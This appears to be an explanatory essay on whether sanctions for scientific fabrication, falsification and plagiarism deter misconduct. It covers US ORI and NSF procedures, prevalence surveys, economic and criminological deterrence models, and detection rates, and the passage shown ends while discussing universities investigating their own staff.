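# Do research misconduct sanctions deter, and what does the record predict for AI conduct codes?

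## Research misconduct and the bodies that punish it

Research misconduct means fabricating, falsifying or plagiarising research. Universities, funding agencies, journals and courts can act against a scientist for it. The consequences range from a letter of reprimand to a ban on public funding, dismissal or a criminal trial. In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees cases in research that the Public Health Service funds. The Public Health Service is a group of federal health agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical science.

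These penalties clearly punish fraud, but it is harder to see whether they reduce it. A grant ban plainly affects the scientist who receives it. Most people who call for tougher rules are thinking of a separate effect, the one on the thousands of others who read about the ban or never hear of it.

Whether sanctions deter misconduct also matters for AI, where companies have published voluntary codes of conduct and governments have begun to write binding ones. Researchers who use AI tools face new rules too. On 14 August 2026 the Office of Research Integrity released guidance for universities on misconduct cases that involve generative AI. Science has used codes, inquiries and sanctions for decades, and its record is the best available evidence of how they affect a community of experts who mostly police themselves.

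### What counts as misconduct

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which ORI belongs, defines the three offences in a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93 (HHS, 2024). Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. A technician who enters weights for twenty mice without weighing them has fabricated data. Falsification means manipulating materials or equipment, or changing or leaving out data, so that the record misrepresents the research. A physician who deletes the three patients who got worse on a new drug and reports the rest as the full trial has falsified the results. Plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without credit. A reviewer who takes an experiment from a confidential grant application and proposes it elsewhere commits plagiarism even without copying its wording. HHS excludes self-plagiarism and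 authorship disputes.

The definition covers proposing, performing, reviewing and reporting research, so an invented preliminary result in a grant application counts as misconduct even if the agency rejects it.

Honest error is not misconduct, and accused scientists often plead it. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025), a guidance document for universities, says a committee should examine whether the mistake happened once or recurs across papers and grant applications, whether a competent researcher could have made it in those circumstances, and whether most of the mistakes pushed the data towards the hypothesis. The last test is the most telling, because honest mistakes should push the data both towards and away from the hypothesis.

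A wide range of questionable research practices falls between error and fraud. These practices distort results but fall short of misconduct, such as running ten analyses and reporting the one that worked. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, puts such behaviour on a continuum from fraud through bias to carelessness. Under the US definition, omitting data can be falsification, but HHS also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community, so the more common a bad habit is in a field, the harder it becomes to punish. Breaches of AI rules can also fall short of misconduct. The consultancy Ankura, in *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, warns universities not to presume that a researcher who violates an AI policy has committed research misconduct.

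The Dutch national code has 61 standards and grades breaches of them: four concern outright misconduct, 19 concern questionable practices and 38 concern minor shortcomings. For *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* (Pet, Tijdink and colleagues, 2026), 332 doctoral candidates at Leiden University graded the breaches themselves, with instructions not to read the code first. The candidates often disagreed with the code. They rated several "minor shortcomings" as misconduct, notably over ethics approval, authorship and transparent reporting, and tended to rate breaches of one plagiarism standard as only questionable. A scientist's own sense of what is serious is evidently a poor guide to what is punishable under the code.

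### Who can punish, and with what

The employer usually has the most direct access to the facts. A university can reprimand, supervise or dismiss a researcher, close a laboratory, and withdraw a degree it awarded. It may hold its staff to stricter standards than the federal ones, and its ruling stands even if ORI decides not to make one.

The funder controls money and access. The eCFR's *Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the measures open to HHS after a misconduct case:

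- a letter of reprimand;
- supervision of the researcher's work on federal grants;
- certification that the data in future applications are authentic;
- special review of funding requests;
- suspension or termination of a grant;
- exclusion from advisory roles, such as seats on review panels;
- correction or retraction of the research record;
- recovery of money already spent.

HHS describes the purpose of these measures as "remedial". Officials who choose among them weigh the seriousness of the conduct, whether it formed a pattern, the harm it did, and whether the scientist accepted responsibility or retaliated against witnesses. The effect on other scientists is not a listed factor, so judging the system by how well it deters means applying a standard that its own rules do not state.

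Debarment is a separate procedure handled by a different official. It bars a person, usually for a fixed term, from receiving grants and contracts from any federal agency, whereas most of the measures above apply only to Public Health Service funds.

A journal can act on a paper but has little power over the researcher. It can publish a correction or retract the paper, meaning publicly withdraw it, for honest error as well as for fraud. ORI may tell a journal that a paper needs retracting, but only the editor can retract it.

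Research misconduct is an administrative offence, and most of its consequences do not involve a judge, though only a court can send someone to prison. Using false data to win public money may amount to fraud, and ORI must promptly refer suspected criminal or civil fraud to the Department of Justice or another investigative body.

### A US case from allegation to penalty

If a postdoctoral researcher tells her university in March 2026 that two figures in a colleague's NIH-funded paper show the same photograph under different labels, the university must follow the 2024 revision of Part 93. That revision applies to allegations universities receive on or after 1 January 2026, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Implementing the Revised Regulation* (2025). Older allegations stay under the 2005 version unless the university and the accused both choose the new one in writing.

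The university does the first and longest part of the work, in stages set out in the eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions*. The research integrity officer, the university official who administers these cases, first assesses whether the allegation fits the definition of misconduct, involves Public Health Service support, and is specific and credible enough to yield evidence. If it meets all three criteria, an inquiry must follow, and the officer must secure the laboratory records, where possible before or when the accused learns of the complaint. The eCFR's *General* provisions limit cases to conduct within six years of the allegation, with exceptions for dangers to public health and for researchers who have since reused or cited the suspect data to their own benefit.

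The inquiry is a preliminary review with a 90-day limit. It can establish only that the allegation may have substance, not that misconduct occurred. An investigation must begin within 30 days of the decision to hold one and then finish within 180 days, unless ORI grants an extension. The committee interviews the accused, the complainant and other witnesses, transcribes every interview, and follows up signs of further misconduct. The accused may not sit in on witness interviews but receives the transcripts, and has 30 days to comment on the draft report.

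To find misconduct, the committee must find a significant departure from accepted practice and a culpable state of mind. The charge must be proven by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not, which is a much lower standard than criminal courts use. The university carries the burden of proof, but it may treat the deliberate destruction of records after an accusation as evidence of guilt.

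State of mind is often hard to prove. A scientist can act intentionally (aiming to carry out the act), knowingly (aware of the act) or recklessly (indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism). In *State of Mind* (2026), the Office of Research Integrity treats image manipulation as possible evidence of intent because it takes an affirmative act, and does the same for falsifications that all support one hypothesis. Carelessness is not enough, so a laboratory head who should have checked a student's data but knew of no particular risk has not been reckless. This protects honest people in chaotic laboratories, but also supervisors who deliberately avoid checking. The National Science Foundation has its own misconduct rule but uses the same three degrees, and its Office of Inspector General tells committees in *Assessing Intent in RM Investigations* (2021) to pick the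 one that best fits each act.

A senior official, who cannot be the research integrity officer, then makes the university's decision. The file goes to ORI, which checks whether the process was fair and thorough, may add its own analysis, and can close the case, settle it or make a separate federal finding. A scientist who receives ORI's charge letter has 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. Under the eCFR's *Opportunity To Contest ORI Findings of Research Misconduct*, the judge reviews only the written record, and the Assistant Secretary for Health may overrule the judge's ruling. The penalties do not take effect during the appeal.

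If every stage takes the full time allowed, the university's process lasts about 300 days without extensions. The regulation sets no deadline for ORI's review.

Congress created ORI in 1993, and the 2005 regulation left the three states of mind undefined. The preamble to the new rule, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), attributes the revision to changes since 2005, including cloud storage and software that detects falsified images. Universities objected to the 2023 draft, and in response HHS extended the proposed inquiry period from 60 days to 90 and dropped a plan to let ORI publish notices of university cases in which ORI itself had made no finding. The second change matters more for deterrence, because a sanction can hardly deter people who never hear about it. HHS estimated that the rule's requirements would take 230 institutions about 221,000 hours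 a year, or about 960 hours each.

Two recent cases, both from allegations that predate the new rule, show how widely sanctions can vary. After Rice University investigated Ariel Fernandez, a former professor of bioengineering, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviewed the file, did further analysis and found that Fernandez had fabricated or falsified NIH-funded research. Fernandez is debarred for 15 years from 25 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NIH Bans Rice University Prof for 15 Years Over Research Fraud*, a summary of the official notice. Daniel Andrade, a former cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma, falsified data in two grant applications and received three years of supervision, according to NIH's *Findings of Research Misconduct*. Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI’s first finding of 2026* (2026) reports that the Andrade case was ORI's first finding of that year,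 after only two in 2025.

### National boards and self-regulation

Other countries divide the work differently. Since 2020, Sweden has sent suspected fabrication, falsification and plagiarism to a national board, which decides whether misconduct occurred. The employer then decides what to do about it. The people who judge the case therefore do not work for the university whose reputation is at stake.

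The United Kingdom leaves both investigation and punishment to employers. Under the Concordat to Support Research Integrity, which dates from 2012 and took its current form in April 2025, employers investigate their own staff and publish annual statements about it. The UK Committee on Research Integrity's *Research Integrity in the UK* (2025) collects the figures, but the committee does not rule on cases. For 2023/24, the university statements reported 228 allegations and 105 investigations, which upheld 52 allegations in full and 12 in part. Over five years, the share of investigations that ended in a fully upheld allegation ranged from 22% to 56%. Analysts found only 67% to 78% of the statements in any one year, so these are minimum counts, and the variation may reflect reporting as much as conduct.

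### How many scientists do it

Surveys give far higher figures for misconduct than any official register. Fanelli pooled seven surveys that asked scientists about their own conduct and found that 1.97% admitted they had fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). Up to 33.7% admitted other questionable practices. In twelve surveys that asked about colleagues, 14.12% of respondents said they knew of someone who had falsified data. Most of the surveys were American, none was more recent than about 2005, and the analysis excluded plagiarism.

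Later estimates are similar. Pet and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, the latest from 2021, as showing that 2% to 3% of researchers admit to misconduct and 10% to 13% to other questionable practices. They describe the misconduct figure as covering the past three years, whereas Fanelli asked whether scientists had ever committed misconduct, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

Official findings of misconduct are orders of magnitude rarer than admissions. Fanelli cites counts of government-confirmed US cases that work out to one scientist in 100,000, or one in 10,000 by another method. About one scientist in 50 admits to misconduct, which is some 200 times the higher of those rates. In the same period, retractions for misconduct made up 0.02% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature.

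Part of the gap arises because admissions are counted per person over a whole career, retractions per paper (one prolific fraudster can account for dozens), and findings per closed case. The survey figures are also biased in opposite directions. People under-report their own offences even anonymously, and Fanelli found that questions using the words "fabrication" or "falsification" drew fewer admissions than softer wording. Reports about colleagues overstate the number of offenders, because ten people in a department may all describe the same one. The 14% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many scientists cheat.

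ORI's procedure accounts for the rest of the gap. Before ORI makes a finding of fabrication, somebody has to notice the problem and complain, the research must have Public Health Service support, the conduct must fall within the time limit, and a committee must establish the scientist's state of mind. Each condition removes cases, so ORI's count leaves out, for example, scientists who fabricate data on a private foundation's money. Checks that don't depend on complaints find more misconduct. Fanelli notes that routine audits by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1977 and 1990 led to findings of serious misconduct against 2% of the clinical investigators, roughly the share of scientists who admit to it in surveys.

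## How a sanction is meant to deter, and how an effect could be measured

Official findings of misconduct are so rare that a scientist who fabricates data can expect to avoid one. Whether the threat of punishment still deters anyone depends on how people weigh a small chance of a heavy loss. Economists and criminologists have studied this question for decades, mostly for ordinary crime.

In *Deterrence*, a review for a volume on criminal justice reform, the criminologist Daniel Nagin distinguishes three ways a sanction can prevent offences. General deterrence is the effect of the threat on people who have never been punished. Specific deterrence is the effect of being punished on the offender's later conduct. Incapacitation removes the opportunity to offend. A prisoner can't rob shops, and a scientist barred from government grants can't falsify data on federal money, even if they still want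 to. If a ban ends a prolific fabricator's career, it prevents that person's future fake papers even if no colleague hears about it.

### The expected penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economist's essay that first appeared in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary choice. A person offends if the offence promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. For someone indifferent to risk, the condition is

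G > p × S

where G is the gain over the honest alternative, p is the chance of punishment (its certainty) and S is what the punishment costs the offender (its severity).

Suppose a faked paper is worth two years of salary to a researcher, and punishment would cost ten. Cheating pays as long as p, the chance of punishment, is below 2/10, or 20%. If p is 1%, the expected loss is only 0.1 years of salary, and doubling the punishment to 20 years raises it to 0.2, a tenth of the gain. To deter this researcher by severity alone, the punishment would have to cost 200 years of salary, which is more than anyone has to lose.

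A researcher who discounts the future at a rate r per year treats a penalty S that arrives t years after the act as S / (1 + r)^t. At 10% a year, a penalty of 10 that arrives five years late counts as about 6.2 when the researcher decides, so the break-even chance of punishment rises from 20% to 32%. Nagin points out that this reasoning is secure only for fines. Someone may rationally prefer to get a non-monetary punishment over with, and a long wait makes it worse for them.

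### Why certainty might matter more than severity

In the formula, a 10% rise in p and a 10% rise in S have the same effect on the product, so it does not support what criminologists often say, that certainty deters more than severity. Becker saw the awkward implication that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch hardly anyone and punish those few very heavily, since catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing.

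Becker's explanation for the greater effect of certainty is that offenders like risk. They can behave this way without enjoying danger if each additional unit of punishment hurts less than the one before. For example, if a penalty hurts in proportion to its square root, a 20% chance of losing 10 counts as 0.63 and a 1% chance of losing 200 counts as 0.14, although the average loss is 2 in both cases. This may well apply to scientists, because once dismissal has ended a career, a longer funding ban takes away little more.

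People also act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. A scientist may know that a colleague lost a job over faked data without knowing whether the funding ban lasted three years or seven. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, stress that people learn from avoiding punishment as well as receiving it, and from other people's experience as well as their own. A researcher who has already faked one figure without consequence has direct evidence that p is low. But people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so a small rise in a tiny perceived risk could have a large effect, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of the economic literature.

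The extra years of a long ban add less to its severity because they come last. To someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, a 15-year ban is only about three times as severe as a three-year ban.

Harsh penalties can also lower p. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. If doubling S from 10 to 20 makes committees half as likely to make a finding, p falls from 1% to 0.5% and the expected loss stays at 0.1. Harsh penalties can also discourage reporting at universities, since a doctoral student who would report a colleague facing a reprimand may stay silent if the colleague faces prison.

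Much of the punishment that follows getting caught is informal. Nagin argues that arrest alone can bring the censure of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing, regardless of the sentence. Scientists may similarly begin to lose their reputation when they are investigated.

### What criminologists have found

Nagin (2013), in the review *Deterrence*, found consistent evidence that police presence deters crime, but at most a modest effect from lengthening prison sentences that are already long. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, similarly concluded from the economics literature that crime responds to police and to good legitimate jobs, with far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

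The best studies of severity compare people on either side of a sharp legal boundary, and Nagin reviews two of them. In Florida, penalties become much heavier at age 18, yet Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending at that age. Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, which set a minimum of 25 years in prison for a third conviction after two serious ones. People with two serious convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. So severity can have some effect, but at an enormous cost per crime prevented.

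The evidence on certainty comes mainly from sudden changes in policing. When a higher terror alert level in Washington put more police around the Mall, crime there fell. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, researchers roughly doubled patrols at high-crime locations, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

Nagin's conclusion is narrower than the usual slogan about certainty of punishment. That certainty depends on the chances that police catch the offender, prosecutors bring charges, a court convicts, and the judge imposes a real penalty. Almost all the evidence concerns the chance of getting caught. Punishment for research misconduct also depends on a series of steps. If one fraud in ten draws a complaint and one complaint in ten ends in a finding, p is 1%. Criminology offers little guidance on whether making the later steps more likely would deter anyone.

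Certain punishment deters only if it is also severe enough to matter. Nagin describes a randomised trial on unpaid court fines in which the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. *Duplicate Submission, Zero Consequences* is a peer reviewer's account of a manuscript sent to two journals at once. The reviewer caught the duplication, but one journal only rejected the paper, the other published it, and nobody notified the researchers' institution. When severity is near zero, even perfect detection would deter nobody. Mears and Stafford argue more generally that certainty, severity and speed act together, so researchers who study one alone, as most have, cannot say when punishment works.

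Applying these results to science raises a more serious difficulty. Nagin attributes most of the deterrent effect of police to their role as "sentinels", whose visible presence prevents offences. The evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others is limited. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Research fraud happens in private and investigators arrive years later, so they resemble detectives more than patrols. Open raw data, or a colleague who routinely sees the original files, would be closer to a patrol.

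### Fraud as a game between author and reader

In Becker's model, an offender faces a fixed probability of being caught, p. In science, p depends largely on whether other scientists check, and their willingness to check depends on how much fraud they expect. *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011) models this as a game. An author chooses an ambitious or a modest project, which succeeds or fails. After a failure, the author can drop the work or fake a result. The journal accepts papers at a fixed rate without looking for fraud. A reader then decides whether to check a published paper, which takes effort but always exposes a fake. An author who is caught ends up worse off, and the reader gains recognition.

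Every outcome of this game includes some fraud, because if every paper were honest, nobody would check, and cheating would then be safe. If checking is worthwhile at all, then in equilibrium authors fake some of their failures and readers check some of the papers. Readers check a fraction G/S of papers, just enough that cheating breaks even on average, where S now includes the forfeited gain. With G = 2 and S = 10, they check 20% of papers. Authors cheat just often enough that checking also breaks even. If a check costs the reader 1 and exposing a fake brings a net reward of 20, then 1/20, or 5%, of published papers are fake.

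In this model, a harsher penalty reduces checking but not fraud. If the penalty doubles to 20, readers need to check only 10% of papers to keep authors indifferent, so the proportion of fakes that escape rises from 80% to 90%. The proportion of papers that are fake stays at 5% because it depends only on the readers' costs and rewards.

Lacetera and Zirulia reach other results that cut against common proposals:

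- Cheaper checking reduces undetected fraud if authors keep doing the same kind of research, but it can also push them into work that nobody checks. In one of their numerical examples, lower checking costs make ambitious papers worth scrutinising. The author switches to modest projects, and the chance of an undetected fake rises from 24% to 27%.
- Less pressure to publish can increase fraud. Competition gives authors more reason to cheat but also gives rivals more reason to check, and the second effect wins unless authors change the type of research they do.
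- Light checking by editors can backfire, because readers relax when they think somebody else may have looked. Heavy checking works. If editors commit to auditing at least G/S of accepted papers at random (20% in the example above), fraud stops altogether.

In the last result, severity matters again because editors who commit to a fixed audit rate don't audit less when penalties rise. Doubling S therefore halves the audit rate they need, from 20% to 10%. Lacetera and Zirulia mention two journals that had tried something similar. *Nature Immunology* checked one randomly chosen accepted paper per issue, and the *Journal of Cell Biology* screened the images in every accepted manuscript.

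These results come from a model and depend heavily on some of its assumptions. In the model, every author would cheat if the gain were large enough, whereas many real scientists wouldn't. Its readers adjust precisely to the level of fraud, which real readers can't know. The model also leaves out whistleblowers in the laboratory, who have seen the data and whose reports don't depend on a stranger's interest in the published paper. The finding about penalties is best read as a warning that harsher penalties can lose their deterrent effect when detection depends on volunteers.

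The model also suggests that known fraudsters are a poor sample of all fraudsters. Suppose a star scientist's projects succeed 98% of the time. Even if the star fakes every failure, only 2% of the papers are fake, too few to be worth a reader's effort to check, so nobody checks and the star can safely fake every failure. Readers do check the papers of an ordinary scientist who succeeds half the time, and with the numbers used above, that scientist fakes only about one failure in 19. Records of detected fraud would then include only ordinary scientists, even though a star is much more likely to cheat when a project fails.

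### Why recorded misconduct is a bad yardstick

Comparing retractions or official findings before and after a sanction can mislead, because a recorded case requires both a fraud and its detection, and stricter enforcement changes both. Suppose a field produces 1,000 fake papers a year and 2% are detected, which yields 20 recorded cases. A new enforcement office triples detection to 6%, and the threat cuts fraud by a quarter, to 750 papers. Recorded cases more than double, to 45, even though fraud has fallen. If the government later closed the office and detection returned to 2%, recorded cases would fall even if fraud rose back to 1,000 papers.

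Harsher penalties can bias the count in the opposite direction. If they make witnesses more reluctant to report misconduct and committees more reluctant to find it, recorded cases fall even though scientists behave no differently.

There is strong evidence that the growth in retractions reflects better detection. Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, found that the rate of retractions had grown by about 20% a year since 1980, while ordinary corrections had stayed level. If scientists were becoming more careless or dishonest, minor corrections should have risen too. Far more journals had begun to retract papers, but the number of retractions per retracting journal had barely changed. Between 1994 and 2011, queries and allegations to the Office of Research Integrity nearly doubled, yet the proportion of its investigations that ended in a finding of misconduct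 did not rise.

Editors also had better rules. According to *Retracted articles in rehabilitation*, 38% of biomedical journals had a retraction policy in 1999 and 65% in 2012. The same bias appears in comparisons between countries. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* found more retractions per author in countries with misconduct policies. Its explanation is that proper investigations uncover all of an offender's bad papers, so the higher rate doesn't show that the policies cause fraud. The paper calls this analysis very coarse.

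Retractions also have mixed causes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* found that only 20% of retractions were for alleged misconduct and that a few prolific offenders strongly affected the totals. The 20% figure is itself uncertain, because nearly 60% of the notices for papers linked to misconduct mention only error, lost data or failed replication, according to Fanelli.

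Criminologists made a related mistake. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, explain that early studies measured the certainty of punishment as prison admissions divided by recorded crimes, then compared it with the crime rate. Suppose two towns of equal size each have 100 real crimes and 10 prison admissions, but one police force records every crime and the other records half. The second town appears to have twice the certainty and half the crime, so the difference in recording alone creates the appearance of a strong deterrent effect. A study that divided misconduct findings by allegations and compared the result with the allegation rate would have the same problem.

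### Designs that partly escape the problem

Systematic screening applies the same search to every paper instead of relying on complaints. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) inspected the images in 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. They found problematic figures in 3.8% of the papers, and at least half of these had features that suggested deliberate manipulation. The problem grew markedly over the last decade of the sample, contrary to Fanelli's reassuring account. This trend is more informative than a retraction curve because the same people applied the same test to every year. Authors with one problematic paper were also more likely to have others, so incapacitating a repeat offender prevents more than one fake.

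Screening misses invented numbers, cannot establish intent, and may teach fraudsters to avoid the kind of fake that gets caught. But it does show that retractions capture few of the problems in published papers. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* began with a random sample of 80 articles on bleeding around the brain and soon found duplicated images. It reported that publishers had corrected few of the affected papers.

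Anonymous surveys can capture misconduct that nobody detected, and they can measure perceived risk, which is what deterrence theory concerns. In *Knowledge, attitudes and practices about research misconduct among medical residents*, a survey of 6,200 trainee doctors in southwest China, 93% of those who thought the consequences of misconduct were slight reported having committed some form of it, compared with 30% of those who thought the consequences were serious. The difference may reflect deterrence, or it may arise because trainees who cheat and get away with it come to think the consequences are slight. Trainees who had attended a research integrity course also had about four times the odds of reporting misconduct, though the course probably didn't cause it.

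Repeating a survey before and after a rule change would help show whether behavior changed when the rule did, but a tougher climate can also make people less willing to admit misconduct. Fanelli notes that admissions have become less common over time while reports about colleagues have not, which could mean that researchers have become more honest, more cautious about admitting misconduct, or both.

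Natural experiments can test whether a sanction caused a change in conduct. A rule reaches some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as with Florida's eighteenth-birthday cutoff, and the unaffected group shows what would have happened without the rule. In science, the nearest equivalents are reforms that reach one funder, country or province before another, as in the Chinese provincial study discussed under national regimes. Even with a good comparison group, the result will mislead if the outcome is retractions and the reform also improved detection. The most convincing design would therefore pair a natural experiment with systematic screening.

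Random audits can both measure misconduct and deter it. Because the files are chosen at random, the results estimate how common detectable misconduct is among everyone eligible for audit. To measure general deterrence directly, a funder could warn a randomly chosen half of its grant holders that audits were likely, then audit both halves equally and compare how much misconduct turned up in each. Auditors can still miss a careful fabricator who has forged the underlying records, but that would affect both groups similarly unless the warning prompted better forgeries.

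## The chance of being caught: detection and investigation

Hardly anyone audits research at random, so a fabricated paper is usually exposed only when somebody notices something odd and acts on it. Suppose a biologist reuses an old photograph of protein bands as the result of a new experiment and makes up the measurements in the table beside it. A labmate, a journal's image checker, a stranger reading the paper online or a rival who repeats the experiment might detect the fraud, but each sees a different part of it.

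### How a fabricated paper comes to light

Colleagues are the people most likely to catch fabricated data, because they know whether the samples existed and who used the microscope that week. They can also catch it before publication. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds about a quarter of the federally supported basic research at US universities, and its Office of Inspector General (OIG) handles misconduct complaints about that work. NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2025 to March 2026 lists three new cases. In one, a graduate student had fabricated results in a dissertation, and the problem surfaced before publication. In another, a student confessed to falsifying images as soon as the research integrity officer outlined the allegations, but by then the raw data no longer existed. NSF OIG doesn't say who complained, but few people outside the laboratory or the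 thesis committee could have seen the work.

ORI's annual reports don't break allegations down by who made them, so they don't show what share comes from colleagues. Many colleagues evidently stay quiet. In the surveys Fanelli pooled, about one scientist in seven knew of someone who had falsified data, whereas ORI received 446 allegations in 2025. A doctoral student who reports her supervisor risks her reference, her salary and often her project, and ORI's job includes responding to complaints of retaliation.

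Journals see only the manuscript, so a peer reviewer has little chance of spotting competently invented numbers, but a reused photograph can be detected on the page. The image survey by Bik and colleagues found problems in 3.8% of papers overall, and it allows a rough comparison between journals that screen images and journals that don't. The rate was 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which screened, and 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*, which did not. Screening probably explains part of that gap, but the journals also differ in their fields and authors, and someone with a doubtful figure may send it to a journal that doesn't screen. Image screening would not catch our biologist's table.

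Anyone can examine a paper after publication. *Retractions in Rheumatology* (Vettori and Iudici, 2026) compared 381 retracted rheumatology papers with 15,308 from the rest of medicine. In the larger group, journals or publishers requested 37% of the retractions, outside parties 29%, and the authors' own institutions or companies 9%. These figures cover retractions for every cause, including honest error, and the outside parties include any investigator other than ORI, so 29% is not the share that volunteer image sleuths uncover. The journals' share also depends on a few mass retractions. In 2023, publishers retracted papers that came from paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers and authorship) or had passed through rigged peer review, and 74 of that year's 105 rheumatology retractions came from a single publisher, Hindawi. Even so, 9% is strikingly low for institutions, which hold the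 original data.

Failed replication is a poor way to detect fraud. An experiment can fail to replicate because the first sample was small or the second laboratory used different cells, and the failure gives nobody access to the original records. Replication also misses fabricated results that happen to be correct, and a successful replication can even help a fabricator. In the third of the new NSF cases, a university found 16 instances of falsification, fabrication or plagiarism by a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a grant) across four papers and a preprint. The investigator's defence included recent scientific developments that supported the research. NSF OIG dropped one plagiarism allegation but did not change its view of the data.

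Even detected frauds take a while to be retracted. The median time from publication to retraction was 17 months in the wider medical group and 18 months in rheumatology, where 31% of papers took more than three years, 18% took more than five, and the slowest took over 18 years. Retractions for misconduct took 18 months, against 13 for data errors, and Vettori and Iudici found no improvement since the 2000s. These figures exclude frauds that have not yet been retracted, so the typical fraud lasts longer than the typical retracted one.

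A delay of this length probably weakens deterrence less than the low chance of detection does. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, an 18-month wait reduces the weight of a penalty by only about 13%.

### From allegation to federal finding

If the biologist has NIH funding and someone complains, the case may eventually reach ORI. The table combines counts from ORI's *Annual Report 2025* and *Annual Report CY 2024*.

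| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Total closed | 119 | 177 |
| Closed before a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
| Closed after an investigation | 80 | 127 |
| University found no misconduct, ORI agreed | 31 | 43 |
| University found misconduct, ORI declined to pursue | 43 | 82 |
| ORI made its own finding | 6 | 2 |

The rows cover different sets of cases, so dividing 2 findings by 446 allegations would be misleading. ORI opens a case when it receives a university's completed investigation report, so a complaint from 2025 may not be counted as closed until 2027 or later. ORI also carried 231 cases into 2025, and on these figures at least 200 were still open at the end of the year.

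The outcomes of closed investigations are easier to compare. Universities had found misconduct in 84 of the 127 investigated cases that ORI closed in 2025, counting both the cases where ORI made a federal finding and those it declined to pursue. ORI made a finding in 2 of those 84 cases (about 2%), compared with 6 of 49 (about 12%) in 2024.

A decision not to pursue a case doesn't clear the scientist. ORI uses it when it judges that a separate federal finding isn't warranted, that the university's own penalties are sufficient, or both. The university may already have reprimanded or dismissed the person, so the 82 scientists behind those cases (or somewhat fewer, if any had more than one case) did not necessarily go unpunished. The main difference is that ORI publishes its own findings with names attached, while a university's penalty may be known only to the department and so deter few people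 outside it.

ORI usually makes about ten misconduct findings a year, but it made only two in 2025, the fewest since at least 2006, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025), an article from Retraction Watch. The count was also low in 2021, when ORI made three findings and a spokesperson blamed COVID closures and staffing, and in 2016, when it made seven and the director of the time pointed out that many cases properly end without a misconduct finding.

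NSF cases can also end without a federal penalty even when investigators confirm that data were fabricated or falsified. NSF OIG's *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025) concerns two university researchers who won NSF awards with proposals that cited a paper containing such data. The investigators confirmed that the data were bad but concluded that NSF had not relied significantly on the paper when it made the awards. The Department of Justice declined to prosecute, and the office closed the case with no further action. The biologist in our example could therefore keep the grant even if investigators confirmed that the data were bad.

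### Fewer investigators

Both offices have lost staff since early 2025, though the official record for ORI is incomplete. HHS's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committees* for fiscal year 2026 allots ORI 23 full-time posts and about $15 million. An earlier budget plan showed 42 posts for fiscal 2025, but ORI may never have filled them all. An archived staff page, which HHS has since taken down, listed about two dozen people in March 2025. Only some of them investigate. Retraction Watch counted six scientist-investigators in ORI's oversight division in February 2025, after that month's departures.

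ORI closed about 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 but made fewer findings, and its decisions not to pursue a case nearly doubled. Staff losses may well have contributed. A finding has to survive a possible appeal before an administrative law judge, so it presumably takes far more work than a letter accepting the university's result. An office short of investigators could therefore clear its backlog by making fewer findings. ORI has not said that it did this, and 2025 may also have brought weaker cases.

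The loss at NSF is better documented. NSF's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut its inspector general's office from 92 full-time posts to 70. Only 61 people remained when the office wrote its part of the request, and three more were due to leave in February 2026. The posts of inspector general and deputy were vacant. These numbers include auditors and support staff, but the misconduct team seems to have lost a larger share of its people than the rest of the office. Retraction Watch reported in February 2025 that most, if not all, of the office's research investigators were leaving.

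NSF made its inspector general responsible for handling misconduct cases in 1991, and the office hired scientists to do the work. Under an interim arrangement that NSF attributes to "workforce challenges", the office now receives complaints, passes them to the university that holds the award, and forwards the university's report to NSF for a decision. The office had usually asked the university to investigate first, so the main loss is probably the specialist scrutiny that followed. The office has also stopped recommending specific sanctions, again citing staffing, according to Cohen Seglias' *After Misconduct, Debar, Retrain?*, a law firm's summary of a trade newsletter. Paul Thaler, a partner at the firm, expects less transparency but little change in outcomes, because NSF always made the final decision.

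The same budget request describes the office's vigilance as "a meaningful deterrent" to research misconduct but offers no evidence. If the claim is right, misconduct on NSF grants should rise as scientists learn about the cuts, though the official counts would measure any rise poorly.

### Universities as judges of their own staff

With fewer federal investigators, investigations depend more on the universities, which have a conflict of interest. A university that finds against a leading professor can lose grants, face demands to repay money and suffer months of bad publicity. The committee members may know the accused, and the administrators who receive the report are responsible for the university's income and reputation.

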